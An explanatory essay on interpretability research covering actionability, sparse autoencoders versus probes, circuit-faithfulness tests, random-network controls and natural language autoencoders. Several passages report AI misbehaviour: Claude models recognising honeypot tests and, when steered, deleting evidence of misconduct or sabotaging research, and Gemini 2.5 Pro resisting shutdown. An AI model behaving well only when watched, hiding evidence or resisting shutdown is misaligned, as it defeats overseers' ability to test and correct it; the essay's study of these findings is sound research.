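Orgad and colleagues grade work on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely someone has specified the action, from "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how good the evidence is that the action works. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that MLP layers work as a kind of memory, in which a pattern in the input serves as a key that retrieves a stored value. Their proposal scored low on both because they recommended no particular action. Other researchers later used the idea to build and test methods for editing what a model has stored,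 which scores high on both. Orgad and colleagues give this as a reason not to demand immediate uses from all research, though they think the field rewards such uses too little. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, reviewers flagged more than a fifth of the submitted papers as not actionable enough.

What counts as a useful explanation also depends on who will act on it. Orgad and colleagues distinguish five audiences:

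| Audience | Example of a decision | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Which training data to remove, or which behaviour to change | Analysis of individual training examples; methods for changing behaviour |
| Engineers who deploy a model | How to fix a fault in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Experts such as doctors | Whether the reasoning behind an output is sound | Explanations in the terms of their own field |
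| End users | Whether to accept or override an answer | A short reason in plain language |
| Policymakers and auditors | Whether a system complies with the rules | A summary of the whole system |

An explanation can be true without helping its audience. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a position paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a heatmap that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. The heatmap does not help a radiologist who has already seen the lesion if it shows nothing about risk factors or what to do next. The paper also reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About three quarters had found the methods at least moderately helpful, but 44 per cent did not know how to check whether an explanation was good.

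Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves the expected score of a decision. They specify the possible states of the world, the available actions and a score for each combination of state and action. They prove that an ideal reasoner who already had a model's input and output would gain nothing from an explanation computed from them. Explanations are valuable because real people cannot extract everything from the data themselves, so researchers need to measure what people do with explanations.

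Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI. Heatmaps of the words that had influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Most of the benefit may therefore have had nothing to do with the explanation's content.

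They also tried a small alignment audit. The task was to tell whether a model's training data had included toxic comments, based on the model's most important sparse autoencoder features on a given text. For an ideal reader, the explanation's value rose up to three features and then levelled off, so three were sufficient. The actual reader was another language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person. Its accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and by 4 with five. A developer who relies on such a reader has to plan for the reader's mistakes as well as gaps in the explanation.

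Orgad and colleagues add that researchers should compare new interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives such as prompting (rewriting the instructions) and fine-tuning (further training on examples). Many papers compare them only with other interpretability methods, which Orgad and colleagues liken to grading on a curve. If one extra line in the prompt fixes a fault, the engineer did not need to look inside the model. They also ask whether a change leaves unrelated abilities intact and works on other models, and they want researchers to use interventions to confirm the explanation itself.

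### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Debugging is a good place to apply these standards because we can check whether a tool helps to find and remove a fault. Sparse autoencoders did poorly in several debugging comparisons in 2025.

For a study published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose the task of detecting users who intend harm, including those who disguise a request with a jailbreak. They trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and tested them on other datasets with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

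An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used only one autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A classifier that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a classifier using a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one using thousands of raw activation values. Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations.

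The autoencoder did help to debug the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, which worked only because the harmless set alone contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before training the final probes, which might otherwise have learned to detect punctuation. But the linear probes' success does not show that an autoencoder was essential even for this debugging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found that simple methods could also expose accidental patterns and poor-quality data.

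Interpretability methods also often did worse than prompting and fine-tuning at steering a language model's behaviour. Orgad and colleagues report this result from AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025.

Later work suggests that these disappointments arose partly because sparse autoencoders can reproduce activations fairly well using the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

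The tool can still be useful for exploring unexplained failures, where nobody yet knows which property to train a probe for. Investigators can use a feature just to form a hypothesis, then test it by other means.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used features in roughly this way when it assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company had tested the model in 100 "honeypot" scenarios, which give a model an opportunity to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model behaved unethically in none of them, but in more than 80 per cent its output included a remark that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on being tested.

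Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes how researchers investigated this. They picked 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten were autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two contrasting sentences, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real scenario. Then they ran the scenarios again, suppressing one direction at a time.

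Suppressing any of the 14 features made the model mention tests less often. With some of them, the model also began to misbehave, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of scenarios. For most of the 14, the rate was between 1 and 5 per cent or stayed at zero. Ten randomly chosen features, suppressed just as strongly, produced no misbehaviour, which is decent evidence that the effect did not come simply from disturbing the model.

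It is less clear exactly what the researchers had suppressed. Anthropic could not rule out that some directions mixed recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, though it thought this unlikely given how it had chosen them. In one scenario the steered model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning that normally precedes such an act, which might mean that steering had impaired its reasoning. The effect also varied between tests. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few per cent, or only one or a few cases, in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and remained at zero in a test about financial crime.

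The experiment supports the causal claim that recognising the test contributed to the model's good behaviour in some scenarios. It bears less directly on the release decision. The 8 per cent is how often a deliberately disturbed model misbehaved in situations designed to tempt it, so one cannot compare it with the 1 per cent threshold, which concerns the probability that the model is dangerous. The comparison with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, is more informative. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the same honeypots without any steering, and in over 40 per cent of the sabotage scenarios. If the choice was between the old model and the new one, even the worst steered result favoured the new one. A company with no older model to compare would have learned much less from the experiment.

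Prompting the model with an assurance that the situation is real would be easier than steering, but a model that already treats the situation as a likely test may discount that assurance. Steering does not depend on the model accepting what the prompt says. Such methods are still needed, because Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Its internal representations also appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

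### A clinical test of correcting errors

Anthropic's experiment exposed a possible fault, and it could succeed by making the model behave worse. Improving a model's behavior is harder. Basu, Patel and colleagues tested whether researchers could use a model's internal information to correct its mistakes in medical triage in *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026).

One study used 400 short cases, half written by a physician for the study and half taken from real patient messages. Physicians judged that 144 of them described a hazard requiring action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model, detected 65 of the 144, or 45 per cent. Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts that people can inspect and adjust, detected 51. Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with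 an AUROC of 0.98.

The team then tried to turn this information into better answers. In Steerling they adjusted the concepts most associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen they amplified autoencoder features associated with hazards. They also computed the average difference between Qwen's activations for hazards it had caught and hazards it had missed, and added this direction at layer 22 or layer 23 while the model was answering. These were the results at the most successful settings, with a random control for Steerling:

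| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction added at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction added at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

In the physician-written cases, adjusting the relevant concepts in Steerling was no better than adjusting random ones, and both did more harm than good. The best method for Qwen needed ten times the standard strength to achieve a net gain of 15 cases, and it still left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. At the standard strength, it corrected five cases and lost five others.

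Basu and colleagues overstate the gap between Qwen's internal knowledge and its output when they put it at 53 points. They subtract the percentage of hazards that Qwen caught, 45, from the probe's AUROC, which is not a percentage of hazards caught. Their software for scoring Qwen's answers also searched for set phrases such as "call your doctor", so it missed advice worded in other ways. With a better version of the software, Qwen's detection rate was 73 per cent.

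The probe's score has a problem too, because the probe may have partly detected style and vocabulary, much like the question marks in DeepMind's data, rather than a medical judgement that the model had made and failed to act on. The physician-written cases contain 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases are real messages. Labelling every physician-written case hazardous and every real message harmless, without reading any of them, would give an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe scored 0.96 even at the model's earliest layer, before much processing had taken place.

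These weaknesses matter less for the attempts to correct errors, because the software treated steered and unsteered answers alike. The autoencoder result is the least informative. The team had to train its own autoencoder on only the 400 cases, and it was not very sparse, using an average of 1,455 features per token. A better autoencoder might have had some effect. The study shows that a probe's high score is a poor guide to whether steering will work. It does not show that steering cannot correct errors in general, because it covers only two small models and one task.

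### Why finding a cause may not provide a fix

Part of the explanation is that a probe may detect information that the model does not use. Changing that information would then not change the model's behavior.

Even when a component contributes to an error, self-repair may undo an attempt to fix it. After a change at layer 14, the later layers can supply the same information again or cancel the change. Basu and colleagues suggest that this is why amplifying autoencoder features had no effect, and they propose steering several layers at once. Their poor autoencoder could also explain the failure, and the experiment's results are consistent with either explanation.

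A direction may also capture only part of the cause. In Qwen, the direction that separated caught hazards from missed ones had a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the direction that separated hazardous cases from harmless ones, so a push along one moved the activations only half as far along the other. A stronger push can compensate, but it also moves the activations further in other directions, and a strong enough push makes the model's output incoherent. Similarly, repairing a fault by changing a component that serves several purposes can break something that worked.

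The best place for a repair may be outside the model's activations. DeepMind's researchers, for example, stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from resisting shutdown by rewording the prompt. Other faults may call for different training data. It also matters who found the cause. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that an expert such as a doctor may understand exactly what is wrong with a model but have no authority to retrain it.

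A hospital that could not correct its triage model might still find the probe useful. Basu and colleagues suggest running it alongside the model as an alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. To decide which messages a nurse should read first, the hospital would need to know how many hazards the probe catches and how many false alarms it raises on messages from its own patients, but not why the model misses hazards.

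## Explanations that can be proved wrong

The hospital can run its alarm without explaining the missed hazards, so a false explanation would do it little harm. A developer who retrains or releases a model because of an explanation has much more to lose if the explanation is wrong, and can discover the error before acting only if the explanation is falsifiable.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) pointed out that many popular explanations of neural networks were not stated in a way that could be proved wrong. The paper showed how to improve such a claim step by step, using the example of neurons that respond mainly to one thing, such as curves. The claim that these neurons are the foundation of how networks function is untestable, because nobody can say what it would mean for them not to be the foundation. The claim that we should find such neurons if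 they matter is testable but weak, since a network may contain them without using them. A better claim is that removing them will lower the network's accuracy.

The strongest version of the explanation also predicts that removing the curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in particular, and that removing the most selective neurons should cause the largest drops. It includes a competing explanation, in which the network represents curves as a pattern spread over many neurons. If that is correct, removing the pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons.

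Such predictions sometimes fail. In 2017, researchers found a neuron in a text-predicting network that tracked whether a passage was positive or negative. When other researchers removed it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

### A test in six steps

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, add two more standards. An explanation should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the work or vary the inputs. It should also be predictive, so that they can say in advance what the model will do in conditions nobody has tried. Together with falsifiability, these standards suggest a procedure:

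1. State the claim and the inputs it covers, for example that the "known answer" features make Claude 3.5 Haiku answer questions about people instead of declining.
2. Predict what changing those features will do and roughly how much, and write down which results would count against the claim.
3. Make the change and measure the effect.
4. Make an equally strong change to randomly chosen components, and to any component that a rival explanation picks out.
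5. Check that the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks stays the same.
6. Repeat the test on new inputs, preferably some for which the rival explanations lead to different predictions.

Observing that a feature is active does not show that it affects the output. Two features can both be active on a prompt when only one of them affects the output, according to a May 2026 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research.

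The comparison with random components has already proved useful in the medical triage study, where adjusting random concepts in Steerling corrected more missed hazards than adjusting the relevant ones. Comparing a repair with a new prompt tests whether the repair is useful, but doesn't test whether the explanation is true.

### A neuron that could mean "doctor" or "male"

An explanation can pass the first five steps and still be wrong. Lee and colleagues give an imaginary example in which a translation model turns "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence does not give the doctor's sex, but the Spanish one has to, and the model used the masculine. An auditor wants to know whether it did this because of the profession.

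Suppose that researchers find a neuron that causes the model to write the masculine "el". In the data they have, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could therefore mean "doctor" or "male", and no amount of testing on similar data will settle which. They need sentences that separate the two, such as the middle two of these:

| Sentence | Neuron means "doctor" | Neuron means "male" |
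|---|---|---|
| The doctor lost his keys | active | active |
| The doctor lost her keys | active | inactive |
| The plumber lost his keys | inactive | active |
| The plumber lost her keys | inactive | inactive |

If the neuron is active for both the female doctor and the male plumber, neither label is right, and the neuron may respond to anyone who is a doctor or male.

Lee and colleagues reason that a neuron that means "male" would not imply bias. Even if that is true of the neuron, the model could still be biased. The original sentence doesn't specify the doctor's sex, so if a "male" neuron is active there, an earlier part of the model must have treated the doctor as male. To test whether the profession caused this, the auditor could swap "doctor" for "nurse" or "plumber" in the same sentence. If the model uses the masculine as a grammatical default, the neuron should be active for all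 three.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Claims about circuits need more elaborate tests because they involve many components at once. The best-known tests come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied sentences about Mary and John and found a circuit made up of 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Performance was measured as the model's score for the right name, Mary, minus its score for John. This difference averaged 3.56 for the whole model, which preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time.

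To run part of the model alone, they "knocked out" the other heads. They replaced each head's activation with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names, which removed the information about who was who but kept the grammar. Let F(X) be the average lead when only the heads in X work normally. M is the set of all heads, C is the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit with the heads in K knocked out as well. A good circuit should meet three conditions:

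- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there is some set K of other heads in the circuit for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K∪{v}))| is large.

A faithful circuit performs about as well as the whole model, a complete one includes everything the model uses for the task, and a minimal one includes no unnecessary components. The completeness test removes a set of components, K, from both the circuit and the model to account for self-repair. GPT-2 small has backup heads that copy the right name only when the usual name-copying heads are disabled. A circuit without these backups would match the model under normal conditions, and the omission would show only when someone disabled the usual heads in both.

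A toy example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that two different circuits can explain the same behavior equally well. The input is 0 or 1, and two nodes, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if either node is 1, so it always equals the input. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of outputs it gets right when both inputs are equally common. The circuit {A}, which keeps A and sets B to 0, is always right, so it is perfectly faithful, and so is {B}. Both circuits are the same size, so choosing the smallest faithful circuit does not determine which one is the explanation.

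The completeness test rules out the circuit {A}. If we knock out A in both the model and the circuit, the model still gets every answer right through B. The circuit has nothing left, so it always outputs 0 and is right half the time, which makes the gap in accuracy 0.5. {B} fails for the same reason, and only {A, B} passes all three tests.

Real circuits are much harder to check. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so researchers can test only some of them. Wang and colleagues reported that their own circuit failed the most demanding tests. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same criteria to heads that let a model learn labels from examples in its prompt. On one kind of label, 79 heads alone scored −0.28, compared with 0.55 for the intact model and −0.65 for a random set of about the same size. The circuit had clearly captured something, but it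 was not faithful. An enlarged set of 189 heads scored 0.89, but outperforming the model also counts against faithfulness because the formula counts differences in either direction. The paper acknowledges that the account is not minimal.

The result also depends on the choice of F. A circuit could give Mary a higher probability than John while giving most of its probability to some third word. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) reports that many circuits found by earlier methods performed the task poorly in isolation. The choice of sentences also matters, because a circuit described as the circuit for a task may be specific to one way of phrasing it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on such sentences, −0.41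 when they contained filler, and −0.62 when they mentioned three people.

Knocking out heads shows which ones matter but not what they do. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests explanations of what they do. If a head only signals that the second name in a sentence is a repeat, its activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any other sentence where that is true, whoever the people are and whatever they are doing. Researchers swap in activations from such sentences throughout the model, wherever the explanation implies that the swap is harmless. If performance falls, the explanation has left out something that the model uses. Even if performance holds up, the explanation may still fail on other sentences.

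### Why Claude gave wrong answers under "harm pressure"

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) described an investigation that used several of these steps on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 questions in a set with two possible answers each. When researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, it got only 62 right (48.1 per cent). They called this effect harm pressure.

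One possible explanation was that the harmful context changed what the model represented as true. If so, a feature that normally marks the correct answer should have been more active on the wrong answer than on the correct one. In 93 per cent of cases, it was still more active on the correct one.

Another explanation was that the model selected the correct answer as usual and then switched at the last moment. Certain attention heads normally find the correct answer and carry it forward to the output. If a later step had switched the answers, the heads should still have attended to the correct one. Under harm pressure they often attended to the wrong one, so the interference had to come earlier.

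The remaining explanation was that features involved in refusing requests disturbed those heads. The researchers found a "refuse and redirect" feature, which in ordinary text is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Accuracy rose to 93 per cent when they suppressed this feature everywhere, and also when they suppressed it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads. (A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and attends most where the two match best.) The narrower intervention is better evidence because it also tests the route by which the feature is supposed to act.

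The researchers expected the feature to work against the "correct answer" features, but they found almost no interaction between them. Instead, the feature interacted with features that detect harmful phrases, and lowered attention to those phrases. The effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features.

Another failed prediction is more troublesome. If this account were complete, accuracy should have recovered whether the researchers made the wrong answer seem more harmful or the correct answer seem less harmful. The first change raised accuracy to 81 per cent, but the second did not consistently restore it. Anthropic suggests that the model may assess harm using many features across many layers, so suppressing one is not enough. That is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result and have not tested it.

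Anthropic presented the work as preliminary, and it omits two of the six steps. First, the researchers do not report suppressing a random feature with equal strength. This matters less than usual, because a random disturbance is unlikely to raise a model's accuracy from 48 to 93 per cent. Suppressing other refusal features would be more informative, since the claim is that this one in particular is responsible. Second, they do not report checking whether the suppression changed unrelated behaviour. They found signs of a similar mechanism when the model declines to diagnose medical symptoms or to forge an invoice, so suppressing the feature permanently might weaken refusals that a developer wants to keep.

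The researchers also asked whether the model was strategically withholding the right answer. With two options, random guessing would score 50 per cent, and a model that reliably chose the wrong answer would score close to zero. The model's score of 48.1 per cent looks more like confusion than strategy, which fits the finding that the heads attended similarly to both answers.

### Features that do not carry over

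The harm-pressure explanation has been tested on only 129 questions of one kind, and explanations often fail on other kinds of text. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, in which a refusal feature found in chat-formatted text did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. A developer who used such a feature as an alarm could measure excellent sensitivity on chats and then miss a harmful request inside a web page the model was reading.

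Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three standards, and none meets all three. They judge sparse autoencoders not reproducible, partly because the features depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Concept bottleneck models, which base their predictions on concepts chosen by experts, are falsifiable but not predictive. Maps of what a model attends to meet none of the standards. Probes are reproducible, but Lee and colleagues rate them "maybe" on the other two. These ratings are judgements about whole families, so a careful study with a weak method may still be better than a careless one with a strong method.

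### Many explanations of one network

Sometimes too many explanations pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit could be read as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways, giving 45,543 explanations in all.

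Many of these explanations are incompatible. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, and not both are", or as "the first is 1 and the second is not, or the other way round". The two formulas always give the same output, but they use different intermediate steps.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network whose internal states responded to interventions as the algorithm's did. The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one.

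Language models may be less ambiguous than this. Training the small networks to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, and a language model has to do many things with the same components. The circuit count also came from a fairly lenient test, since each circuit only had to give the right outputs by itself. Some of the 85 would presumably fail a completeness test, as {A} did. But the matches to algorithms came from a stricter test that included interventions, which still found thousands.

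### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

Interpretability research has produced similar results. Replacing a network's weights with random numbers erases what it learned, leaving no learned mechanism to explain. Yet some heatmaps of image classifiers look nearly the same afterwards, as Leavitt and Morcos noted, because they mostly trace the edges in the picture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists similar findings for probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits.

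The remedy is to run the whole method on random networks too and see how often they do as well as the real one. With N random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

so if none of 20 random networks matches the real one, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. This control need not be expensive. Researchers can often randomise one part of a model, or shuffle the labels, without training the model again.

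*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such comparisons, each with 100 random networks. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did far better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but they were not significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random versions only in the middle layers.

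In the remaining comparison, probes read the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations. The embeddings accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation before any layer had processed them, and about 38 per cent after passing through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and by the last layers they were clearly better than random ones. The model therefore built some of its "map" in its layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

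BERT's activations may still contain information about sentiment despite these results. Words such as "terrible" already carry it, and much of it remains after passing through random layers. A probe's success is therefore poor evidence that a model has inferred what the probe detects. This adds to the doubt about whether the triage study's probe detected a judgement the model had made.

### Whether there is one true explanation

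Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that faithfulness is well defined. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, in which the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, in which they also go through the same steps. Suppose an explanation implies that the activations at layer i should be s(i), and the model's actual activations are x(i). The explanation is faithful, for a given range of inputs, to the extent that s(i) is close to x(i) at every layer. Two accounts of XOR that agree on every output can still differ on this measure because their intermediate steps are different.

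Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each model has a single ideal explanation for researchers to aim at. They adapt an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons, which is that it would be a miracle if a theory made many accurate new predictions without being at least roughly true. Similarly, it would be a strange coincidence if an explanation correctly predicted a network's activations layer after layer, including when researchers intervened, while the network was really doing something else. They add that current statistical tests may be much too weak to justify this conclusion.

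The results of Méloux and colleagues are a problem for this argument because such coincidences were common in their networks. Several algorithms matched the same network's internal states perfectly, even under interventions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the networks were tiny, and that a larger one offers many more chances for a false explanation to fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a middle position, that even if there is one true explanation, researchers can claim to have found it only if their evidence rules out the others. In the example with nodes A and B, the true explanation is that both nodes copy the input and either is enough. Researchers can find this if they set A and B by hand as well as checking the outputs, but not from the outputs alone.

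I think this is the right way to see the disagreement: faithfulness can be well defined even when nobody has measured it well enough.

People also need more than faithfulness from an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a printout of every calculation a network performs on an input is perfectly faithful but explains almost nothing. A useful explanation has to be shorter, so it loses some precision, and they accept that how much it can lose depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to make a crude change to a model can tolerate more error than someone who wants to guarantee its behaviour.

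### When rival explanations affect a decision

Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that having several valid explanations is harmless if people only want to predict or control a model. This is true for some decisions. All 45,543 explanations of the XOR network give the same outputs for the same inputs, so a person who only needs those outputs can use any of them. The same is true of the hospital's alarm, as long as its patients' messages stay similar.

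An explanation can be good enough for predicting a network's output but not for repairing the network. Suppose the network with nodes A and B does something dangerous, and an engineer removes A, believing it is responsible. The behaviour continues through B. The explanation "A causes the output" had passed a test of faithfulness, but it was incomplete. An engineer who had tested for completeness would have removed both nodes.

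Rival explanations also matter when a model is used in new conditions. The "doctor" and "male" explanations of the neuron give the same predictions on all the old data but different predictions for the first female doctor. An auditor must determine which explanation is right to decide whether the model discriminates.

As with the decision to release a model, a developer needs to find out which of the surviving explanations is right only if they would lead it to act differently and an experiment that can tell them apart is worth the effort. For the translation model, a few sentences about female doctors and male plumbers could be enough. The developer may not know which experiment to run on a large model with backup mechanisms that nobody has found yet.

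## Explanations that are affordable at scale

Running such experiments on a large model takes a lot of skilled work. Anthropic estimated that tracing a circuit by hand took a few hours per short prompt, and only about one attempt in four gave satisfying insight. If every attempt takes three hours, one satisfying explanation takes about 12 hours, and a thousand would keep six people busy for a year.

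Costs like these grow with the size of the model, the number of behaviours that need explaining and the number of conversations that someone has to monitor. A larger model mostly adds computing costs. It has more features, so researchers need more data to train a sparse autoencoder on it, but they can collect the data quickly. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes gathering 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open-weight model. If neurons are as easy to interpret as Goodfire's later results suggest, some of the autoencoder training may be unnecessary.

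Explaining more behaviours takes more human labour, since trained researchers have to interpret what the tools produce. The method also has to run on every conversation it monitors, so the computing required grows with the number of conversations. A method that is practical for one investigation can take far too many resources to use on a service with millions of users.

Researchers can save labour by having AI agents write explanations, as Tigges and colleagues did for neurons, or by training a model to put activations into words. They can settle for monitoring conversations with a probe that detects one kind of harm, and use slower methods only on the conversations it flags.

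### Turning activations into text

A sparse autoencoder squeezes an activation into a few features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) squeezes it into a few short paragraphs of English, which anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. The method works like this:

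1. Researchers run text through the model they want to study and record one activation, h, often from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The "activation verbaliser", a copy of the model, receives h inside a fixed prompt, in a place where it would normally find the embedding of a token. It then writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The "activation reconstructor", a copy of the model's layers up to the one where h came from, reads only the explanation and produces its own estimate of h.
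4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between the estimate and h.

The team scores the result by how much of the variation in the activations it recovers:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the estimate) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 is therefore no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression because its target, the activation h, is known. The verbaliser has no correct explanation to copy, so it learns by reinforcement. In the versions for open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write explanations like those that help the reconstructor recover h most accurately.

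This fails if the verbaliser starts as a plain copy of the model, which writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a middle layer in place of a token. So the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training both copies on these guesses gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

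### Why the training does not reward true explanations

The score depends only on how well the reconstructor recovers h. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "a recipe for bread" whenever the model was processing a contract, and the reconstructor learned to turn those words into the activation for a contract. The score would be as good as if the explanation were true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one version of this problem, a private code hidden in the wording. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. None of these changes reduced the score much, so the reconstructor was mostly using the meaning of the text. But that meaning can still be false, and these tests would not detect it, because a false explanation such as "a recipe for bread" keeps its meaning when translated.

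*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by asking Claude for false initial guesses. The resulting NLA scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from honest guesses, but a judge model rated 99.3 per cent of its claims about the text implausible. Even in the honest version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 per cent to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning.

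One likely reason is that most of the useful information is in the last paragraph of an explanation, which usually quotes the end of the text. Claude tended to quote the ending correctly even when told to lie, and an NLA trained on the last paragraphs alone scored 0.67. The rest of an explanation can then be wrong without lowering the score much.

The same experimenters also added a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed to every initial guess. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, presumably because space was limited and the sentence gave the reconstructor no information about h. So the training removes useless text, but it can leave false text that helps with reconstruction.

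Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is much more accurate than these small ones. About 64 per cent of its claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28 per cent of its claims about particular people or things and 24 per cent of its claims about details. Its score was only 0.61, lower than the score of the NLA trained on lies, so the score is a poor guide to which NLA is more accurate.

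### Tests of what the explanations contain

Since the score cannot show whether explanations are true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them in five settings where they knew some of the information the activation should contain. Performance improved during training, though sometimes only slightly, as on one classification test where it rose from 83 to 86 per cent. They point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so although the tests show that NLAs carry information, they don't show that an NLA is needed to get it.

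They also ran an intervention test, in which they gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. The explanation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, put both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the results. This worked about half the time, giving endings such as "a ferocious mouse". The explanation therefore captured something that affected the output, but the failures suggest it did not capture everything.

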